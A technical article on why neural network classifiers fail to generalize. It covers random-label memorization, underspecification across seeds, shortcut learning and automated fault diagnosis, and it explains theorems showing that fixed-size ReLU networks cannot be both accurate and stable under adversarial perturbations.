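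The network had enough capacity, and optimization worked well enough, to fit the random labels, but accuracy on new images was the 10% expected from guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

A new image's random label has nothing to do with the image, so no classifier could do better than 10% accuracy. The trained networks have almost no excess error relative to the best possible classifier, the baseline in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition, so their estimation error is not large. A gap between training and test error can therefore come from noise in the labels, which no change to the network can remove. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share they had changed.

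The experiment also shows that a low training error is weak evidence that a network has learned anything useful. The same Inception architecture, trained the same way, reached 100% training accuracy on both sets of labels.

### A perfect fit to a simple boundary

With random labels there is nothing to learn. Guan (2024), in *How Can Deep Neural Networks Fail Even With Global Optima?*, constructs networks that fit the training data perfectly and still fail on a target that is easy to learn. With one input between 0 and 1, the label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards, and the training set consists of $N$ evenly spaced points. Let $\phi_i$ be a tent-shaped function, built from ReLUs, that rises to 1 at training point $x_i$ and is 0 beyond half the distance to the next point. Near $x_i$, whose label is $y_i$, the network outputs

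$$y_i\,\frac{\max(0,\; \phi_i(x) - b)}{1-b}.$$

This equals the correct label at $x_i$ for every $b$ from 0 up to 1, so the training loss is zero. As $b$ approaches 1, each tent narrows into a spike. The output is nonzero on only a fraction $1-b$ of the interval, or 1% for $b = 0.99$. Everywhere else it is exactly 0, halfway between the two classes.

This version needs more units than examples, but the version with two inputs doesn't. Guan places the training points on a grid and builds one ridge of height 1 for each row and each column. The ridges add up to 2 where a row crosses a column, so a threshold between 1 and 2 keeps only the crossings. A network with two hidden layers of 402 and 2 units, and about 2,000 weights and biases, fits 10,000 points this way. With the threshold at 1.9, the output is zero on about 99% of the square. If the classifier assigns those points to one class, it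 is right about half the time, although a single unit could represent the true boundary.

Guan sets the weights by hand, so the construction doesn't show that gradient descent would find them. It does show that reaching a global minimum of the training loss doesn't guarantee the correct boundary, because the solution with spikes has the same training loss. For a network to learn the correct boundary, something else about training has to favour it.

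A popular explanation is that training favours simple solutions, for instance ones with small weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual solution to success on new cases. Classical theory proves that test error stays close to training error if the whole set of candidate functions is simple enough, but modern networks can represent too rich a set of functions for those bounds to be useful.

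### A sequence of tests

These experiments suggest a way to diagnose a failing classifier. Each test in the table separates some causes and leaves others open.

| Test | Result | Error it points to | What else could produce it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on about 20 examples | Some remain wrong | Optimization, or a mistake in the code | Identical inputs with different labels, strong weight decay, a very narrow network | Code, learning rate, starting weights |
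| Compare training error with a known solution that the network can represent | The known solution is better | Optimization | A penalty or random distortion of the images that only one of them had | Optimizer, starting weights, shortcut connections |
| Compare training error with that of a larger network | The larger one is better | Approximation | The larger one may only be easier to train | Size, after trying other optimizer settings |
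| Compare training and test error | Test error is much higher | Estimation | Noisy labels, test data from another source | Amount of data, weight decay, inductive bias |
| Add training examples | Test error falls | Estimation | The new examples have better labels | Amount of data |
| Test on data from another source | Error rises | None of the three | Harder inputs, different labelling rules | Training data, choice among trained networks |

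Even a modest network can memorize 20 examples, so passing the test with that many means little. Failing it is informative because a lack of capacity is almost certainly not the cause. Weight decay may be an exception, since AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay.

The comparison with a larger network is the easiest to misread. Six ReLU units learned XOR far more often than two, even though two are enough to represent it. In *MD tree*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) note more generally that a large training error alone doesn't show whether the network is too small or its optimizer settings are poor. They define the main cause of a failure as the single setting that would lower the validation error most if changed to its best value.

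Their method predicts this cause from the shape of the loss around the trained weights, including how sharply it curves and whether low-loss paths connect separately trained copies. They tested it on networks with 1,690 combinations of size, data and optimizer settings. The method was right 87.7% of the time on networks trained on a data set it had not seen, about 15 percentage points better than methods based on training and validation error. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

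### An invented example

Suppose a factory wants to detect cracks in photographs of tiles. It has 8,000 labelled training photographs and 2,000 test photographs from the same production line. Inspectors have mislabelled 2% of the photographs in unpredictable ways, so the lowest possible test error is about 2%.

| Network | Training photographs | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 30 layers | 8,000 | 14% | 16% |
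| Plain, 10 layers | 8,000 | 6% | 11% |
| Residual, 30 layers | 8,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Residual, 30 layers | 16,000 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The engineer starts with the plain 30-layer network. It learns 20 photographs without error, so the training code works at least roughly. On the full set, its training error is 14% and its test error is only two points higher, so more photographs would not help much yet.

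The 30-layer network is large enough to reach a training error of 6%, because it could consist of the 10-layer network, which gets 6%, followed by layers that change nothing. At least eight points of its 14% training error are therefore avoidable without enlarging it. Adding more plain layers would probably have made the error worse.

With shortcut connections, the training error drops to 1%. This is lower than the share of wrong labels, so the network has memorized at least half of them. The test error is now eight percentage points above the training error, which suggests estimation error. Doubling the number of photographs lowers the test error from 9% to 6.5%, which confirms this.

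How many photographs would the factory need for a test error of 4%? Above the unavoidable 2%, the error fell from 7 points to 4.5, a factor of 0.643 per doubling. Reaching 2 points takes

$$\frac{\ln(2/7)}{\ln(4.5/7)} \approx 2.84$$

doublings from 8,000, or about 57,000 photographs. This assumes that each further doubling helps by the same factor, which the engineer should check before paying for them.

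### Equally accurate networks that differ elsewhere

The factory then tries the classifier on a second production line. The engineer trains five copies that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the first line, all five have error rates between 6.3% and 6.7%. On 1,000 photographs from the second line, their error rates are 12%, 14%, 18%, 25% and 31%. The standard deviation is 7.9 points, of which the limited number of photographs would account for only about 1.3.

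In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The two XOR networks that agreed at the corners of the square and disagreed at its centre are a tiny example. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a residual network, on ImageNet with different seeds, and adapted BiT, a larger pretrained network, to ImageNet 30 times. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations in percentage points.

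| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Accuracy on ordinary images was at best weakly related to accuracy on the altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have helped.

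If all five tile classifiers had failed on the second line in the same way, the likely cause would instead be a shortcut in the training data, a feature that goes with the label there but not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues, who call this a structural failure, cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the labels, so the most accurate classifier for those images had to use them. Fixing a structural failure means changing the data, which may lower accuracy on the original images. With underspecification, some of the classifiers that are equally accurate on the original data may also work well in the new setting, so extra tests or training requirements can select one without losing accuracy.

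The same problem appears in recent speech recognition models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average word error rate on easy recordings similar to the training data, 4.7% on hard ones, and 18.6% on Common Voice, a set of recordings from another source. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulated medical imaging results to show that variation between seeds also raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

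### When higher accuracy goes with more failures

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average can hide harmful shortcuts. Researchers have often concluded that such shortcuts are rare because, across many benchmarks, networks with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also tend to have higher accuracy on data from elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained up to 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The correlation between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images.

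They had searched for a subset with a negative correlation, so finding one is less surprising, but they measured the correlation on models that weren't used in the search. Random subsets of the images kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had only a weak positive correlation, so the difficulty of the images doesn't explain the result. The subsets they found also varied greatly in size, and the one from a set of sketches of everyday objects had only 250 of the 3,929 images.

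Noisy labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, among models trained on coloured digits with many wrong labels, those that did better on ordinary data did worse on shifted data. When training stopped before the models had memorized the wrong labels, those that did better on ordinary data also did better on shifted data. So an engineer who sees the first pattern should try stopping training earlier before blaming the architecture.

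*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how ordinary training can entrench a shortcut. Most examples contain the misleading feature, and the network soon uses it to classify them confidently. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the network's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct class. When $p$ rises from 50% to 99%, the gradient from that example falls to a fiftieth. The network then learns little about the features that matter and instead memorizes the examples that lack the misleading feature. The paper proposes classifiers that model how the inputs in each class arise.

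A model doesn't always use a misleading feature in its training data as a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) describes models trained on sounds paired with a background noise that indicated their class. When tested without the noise, they recognized fewer examples of every target class than models trained on clean recordings. Yet for one pair, dogs with a ticking clock, there was no sign that the model relied on the clock. Finding out whether a model relies on a feature requires testing the same model with and without it.

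*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that two accurate classifiers for detecting glasses relied on quite different misleading features. Weak classifiers, such as one for dog breeds, often made errors because they underfit or confused similar classes. It therefore makes sense to reduce these ordinary errors before looking for such shortcuts. Other methods, such as the one in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), aim to locate shortcuts within an image. An accurate classifier can also change its answer after a tiny change to the input, which requires a separate test.

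### Tools that look for faults in training

Sometimes the cause is a programming mistake, such as using the wrong loss function, and several tools check for such mistakes automatically. Some apply rules to the training record, for example to flag vanishing gradients or an oscillating loss. Others are trained on programs with known faults that researchers inserted.

For the second kind, *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) assembled 14,227 training runs from 59 programs, using 27 ways of inserting a fault. A standard classifier then predicted the type of fault from the full training record. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of faults of a type that it finds with the share of its predictions of that type that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

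| Type of fault | F1 |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and biases | 0.70 |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 0.52 |
| Loss function | 0.52 |
| Regularization | 0.46 |
| Layers | 0.38 |
| Choice of optimizer | 0.075 |
| Activation function | 0 |

Even deciding whether a run was faulty was hard. The classifier's F1 score was 0.825, but labeling every run faulty would have scored 0.818, because most runs were faulty. The full record was somewhat more informative than the final values alone.

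These tools are also less accurate on unfamiliar programs. In another study, *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) tested a classifier that chose among four types of fault. Its average accuracy per type was 46.9% when its training data included other runs of the same programs and 27.9% when the programs were new, compared with 25% for guessing. Much of its apparent skill came from recognizing the program. Measurements of the loss's curvature did help detect runaway losses in new programs, and the runaway losses usually began at the start of training.

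Giving a language model the source code has worked better. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) measured recall, the share of true faults that a tool identifies. The best existing tool averaged 0.31, while GPT-4, a language model from 2023, averaged 0.91. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so it isn't a full measure of usefulness.

They also looked for alternative repairs that worked at least as well as undoing the known fault. Counting these as correct answers raised the best recall among the older tools to 0.61. A failing network can have several adequate repairs, and a repair that works doesn't always reveal what was originally wrong. For example, shortcut connections fixed the deep plain networks before anyone had explained why those networks trained so slowly.

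### "No free lunch" as a diagnosis

The no-free-lunch theorem, which people sometimes cite to explain a failing network, can't explain a high training error such as the plain 56-layer network's, because it concerns only unseen inputs. It is also too general to explain why a particular network makes errors on new inputs, since it applied equally to the tile classifier with a test error of 16% and the one with 6.5%.

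An experiment can sometimes show that a network has the wrong inductive bias for its task, whereas the theorem implies only that this is possible. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network and a network with three ordinary hidden layers on the same images with true labels. The networks had similar numbers of weights, and both reached 100% training accuracy. On new images, Inception was right 85.75% of the time and the other network 52.39%. Neither capacity nor failure to fit the training data explains the difference, so the remaining explanation is that the two architectures and their training favour different solutions.

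The obvious candidate is convolution, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way loses no information, but it separates related pixels. If convolution is the explanation, this should sharply reduce Inception's accuracy on new images and leave the accuracy of the network with ordinary hidden layers about the same.

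## Accurate but unstable classifiers: when a fixed architecture is the obstacle

A classifier is unstable at an example if a change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, flips its answer although the true label stays the same. A classifier can be right on every training and test example and still be unstable. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove that sometimes no network of a given size is both accurate and stable, although a network of another size is. They also prove that some networks exist that no algorithm can reliably compute.

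### The instability theorem

The theorem concerns ReLU networks with at least two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and hidden layers of fixed widths $N_1, \dots, N_{L-1}$. Let

$$P = (N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1).$$

For certain true labellings $f$, with values 0 and 1, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there are data distributions with the following property. Draw $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples, where

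$$r + s \;\ge\; C \max\!\big(p^{-3},\; (qP)^{3/2}\big)$$

for a certain constant $C$. Then, with probability above $1-p$, three statements hold:

1. Some network $\varphi$ of these widths has $\varphi(x) = f(x)$ at every training and validation example.
2. For *every* network $\hat\varphi$ of these widths, there are at least $q$ examples and a single change $\eta$, smaller than $\varepsilon$ and affecting at most two inputs, such that $|\hat\varphi(x+\eta) - f(x+\eta)| \ge \tfrac12$ at all of them.
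3. A network $\psi$ of other widths has $\psi(x') = f(x')$ at every point $x'$ within $(C\max(r,s)/p)^{-4}$ of an example.

Statement 2 still holds if a cutoff follows the network's output.

### A fragile feature that gives the label away

The proof uses an example in which the true label depends only on the first input, $x_1$, and alternates in stripes. Stripe $k$ runs from $1/(k+1)$ to $1/k$ and has label 0 if $k$ is odd and 1 if $k$ is even, so the stripes get thinner towards zero. The data contain one point per stripe, at $x_1 = 1/(k+\tfrac12)$. The second input, $x_2$, is 0 at points with label 0 and a tiny number $\delta$ at points with label 1. The table uses $\delta = 0.001$.

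| Stripe | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | True label | $\max(0, x_2/\delta)$ | Same unit after setting $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single hidden unit that reads only $x_2$ fits every point, however many there are. A larger architecture can do the same by leaving its other units unused. But a change of 0.001 in $x_2$ flips the predicted label at every point with label 1.

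Other weights can't do much better if the network is small. If we set $x_2$ to 0 at the first 100 points, they all lie on one line. The answer of a network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units is constant on each of at most 12 intervals along that line, by the same count as for the sawtooth. The true labels alternate, so at least $(100-12)/2 = 44$ answers are wrong. A network that fits the original data is right at the 50 points with label 0, which were already on the line, so all its errors are at points with label 1, and a change of size $\delta$ causes each of them.

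A stable network has to follow the stripes instead. Bastounis and colleagues build one from bumps, with one bump for each stripe with label 1. Each bump uses four ReLU units, so a sample of 100 points takes 50 bumps, or 200 units. Any stable network with a single hidden layer needs at least 98 units, because its output must cross the cutoff 99 times along the line. Larger samples include points from ever thinner stripes, so the network has to grow with the data.

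A deep network may not have to grow fast. Ten hidden layers of ten units allow up to $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion, straight pieces along a line. A fairly small deep network could plausibly approximate $1/x_1$ and then fold the result the way the sawtooth network does.

### Why adversarial training does not help here

Adversarial training tries to make a network stable by training it on the worst small change to each example. It looks for the network $\varphi$ that minimizes

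$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \max_{z \text{ small}} \; \text{loss}\big(\varphi(x+z),\, f(x)\big).$$

If the architecture stays the same, statement 2 applies to any network this training produces. In the ten-unit example, a network that remained correct under every change of size $\delta$ would have to classify all 100 points on the line correctly, which is impossible. Beyond a certain level, the network can become more stable only by becoming less accurate.

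As the amount of training data increases, the number of unstable examples that the theorem guarantees grows like $(r+s)^{2/3}$, although this number becomes a smaller share of the data.

Bastounis and colleagues write that accurate and stable networks exist but "modern algorithms do not compute them". Those networks all lie outside the fixed architecture, so training within it cannot find one, although the wording suggests a training failure. If an example counts as an error whenever a tiny change to it makes the network wrong, the problem is approximation error in Bottou and Bousquet's sense, and the remedy is a larger architecture.

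### How far the theorem reaches

The condition on the amount of data contains the power 3/2 because the probability of drawing a point from stripe $k$ falls like $k^{-3/2}$, so $n$ draws produce only about $n^{2/3}$ different points. The constant $C$ in the proof is about four million. For a network with ten hidden units, $q = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the theorem therefore guarantees one unstable point only with about four billion examples. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the number is about four trillion. These figures reflect loose estimates in the proof, since 100 different points were enough in the example above.

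The larger network's guaranteed stability is also very weak in one direction. The network ignores $x_2$, so changing that input can't affect its answer. But with four billion examples, the theorem guarantees the right answer only for changes to $x_1$ smaller than $10^{-67}$. In the thinnest stripes, even the true label can change with a small change to $x_1$. The hundredth point, for example, is only about 0.00005 from the edge of its stripe.

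The theorem covers "uncountably many" functions and distributions, but those in the proof are all variants of this one example, made by changing one number to stretch the stripes and another to shift the points within them. The true labelling has infinitely many stripes, so no fixed ReLU network could reproduce it everywhere. One input also reveals the label through a tiny signal. The theorem doesn't show that any particular image classifier faces a problem of this kind.

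Engineers use larger architectures as their data grow. To check whether size is the obstacle, one can apply adversarial training to a larger network and count its errors on slightly changed training examples. Fewer errors would suggest that it is, but the larger network may only be easier to train.

Bastounis and colleagues call their statements "much stronger" than the textbook no free lunch theorem, under which every learner fails on some target. Their reasons are that every fixed architecture fails on the same function and distribution once there are enough data, and that this happens for uncountably many functions and distributions. They also point out that the no free lunch theorem concerns failure on new cases after too few examples, whereas their networks do well on new cases and fail only under small changes to the input.

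However, neither theorem is simply stronger than the other. The no free lunch theorem covers every learning method, including those that enlarge the network as data arrive, while the instability theorem covers only ReLU networks of fixed size.

### Instability in architectures that are large enough

A network can also be unstable even when a stable network with the same architecture exists. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) constructs data for which a stable and an unstable network with the same architecture both have zero loss on the training and validation examples. With 10,000 examples, the unstable network is unstable on at least 4,800 of them with probability above 99.9%.

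In the unstable network, the region for one class is a cube, and data points lie exactly on its surface. At a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, a tiny random step stays inside only if it points inwards along every axis, which has probability $2^{-n}$. With 20 inputs, that is less than one in a million. Moving the cube's faces slightly outwards makes the network stable against small enough changes.

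The weights of the stable and unstable networks can be arbitrarily close, and the loss does not favor either one during training. Adversarial training could help in this case, according to the paper, but checking every small change takes a great deal of computation when there are many inputs.

Another common safeguard is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of its output. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) explains that if an example's score is a distance $m$ from the cutoff and the slope never exceeds $L$, no change to the example smaller than $m/L$ can flip the answer. But a small slope alone does not guarantee stability. Multiplying every score's distance from the cutoff by 0.001 makes both $m$ and $L$ 1,000 times smaller, so $m/L$ and every answer stay the same. Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist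 for classification problems?*, also question the Lipschitz constant as a measure of stability.

Gradient descent can itself favour unstable networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies examples that are $d$-dimensional vectors of length $\sqrt d$, nearly at right angles to each other. A network with one ReLU unit per example can classify them all correctly and keep its answers when an example is moved any distance up to almost $\sqrt d/4$, which is 25 when $d = 10{,}000$.

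But if gradient flow fits the data, it moves the weights towards a network where much smaller changes to the input can flip the answer. When the number of examples is proportional to $d$ and they are close enough to orthogonal, adding or subtracting a single vector, whose length doesn't depend on $d$, flips the answer for every example.

This holds for a hidden layer of any width, so a wider one doesn't solve the problem. Training favours weights that are small for the margin they achieve in the network's output, and such weights don't necessarily keep the decision boundary far from the data. The proof requires the number of examples to be small compared with the number of inputs, but in experiments the same kind of change also flipped almost all the answers on much larger data sets.

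### Networks that exist but no algorithm can compute

The second theorem of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić is about computing a network from data that an algorithm can read only approximately, because the inputs are real numbers and may have infinitely many digits. The algorithm can obtain every input to within $2^{-k}$, for any $k$, and must work whichever valid approximations it receives.

Its task is modest. For a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, it must compute the outputs at the $r$ training examples. The loss function has to ensure that a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ puts every output within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the correct label, for some $\hat\varepsilon < \tfrac12$. Suppose also that $r \ge 3P$, which means at least 33 examples for ten hidden units. Then for every randomized algorithm and every $p < \tfrac12$, there are training sets on which the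 computed outputs are wrong by at least

$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac34\hat\varepsilon$$

with probability greater than $p$. So no algorithm succeeds on all such training sets with a probability above one half, even though a suitable network exists for each of them.

The proof uses the striped data again and compares two cases:

- If $\delta = 0$, all the points lie on a line and the network is too small to fit them. Whatever its weights, at least one output is wrong by ½ or more.
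- If $\delta = 4^{-n}$, the unit that computes $x_2/\delta$ fits all the points exactly, however large $n$ is. The outputs of any network with nearly the lowest loss are then within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the labels.

The correct results in the two cases therefore differ by at least $\tfrac12 - \hat\varepsilon$ at some point. An algorithm that reads the inputs to within $2^{-50}$ can't distinguish $\delta = 0$ from $\delta = 4^{-30}$, because 0 is a valid approximation of both. So it produces the same results in both cases, and these can't be close to both sets of correct results. Reading more digits doesn't help, since $\delta$ could be even smaller.

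The obstacle here is that the algorithm cannot determine with certainty whether a number is exactly zero. Local minima are not the cause, and even unlimited computing time would not be enough, though it would be for the NP-complete fitting problems.

Data stored on a computer have finitely many digits. If a program treats the stored numbers as exact, it can check whether $x_2$ is zero, and the theorem no longer applies. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that such obstacles disappear or become less severe when inputs and weights come from a discrete set of values. They caution that no algorithm can always determine which discrete value correctly represents a given real number.

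Boche and colleagues also prove that, even with real numbers, an algorithm can fit training data to within any chosen error if some network of the given architecture produced the labels. This doesn't contradict the theorem above, because the condition rules out the case $\delta = 0$, where no network fits. A program can then try one set of weights after another until it finds a good enough fit, although this could take an extremely long time. Even then, no algorithm can always recover the exact function that produced the data.

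Approximate recovery away from the training points can also be infeasible. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) considers algorithms that choose where to sample an unknown network with the S-shaped activation function tanh. For every algorithm that uses at most $10^{71}$ samples, there are two networks whose sampled values differ by only about $2 \times 10^{-69}$ but whose outputs differ by about 0.5 somewhere else. This is again a worst-case result, and it does not establish how common such pairs are.

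There are positive results for some other tasks. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* gives conditions under which algorithms can compute stable networks for inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements. It also describes FIRENETs, a family of networks with proven stability.
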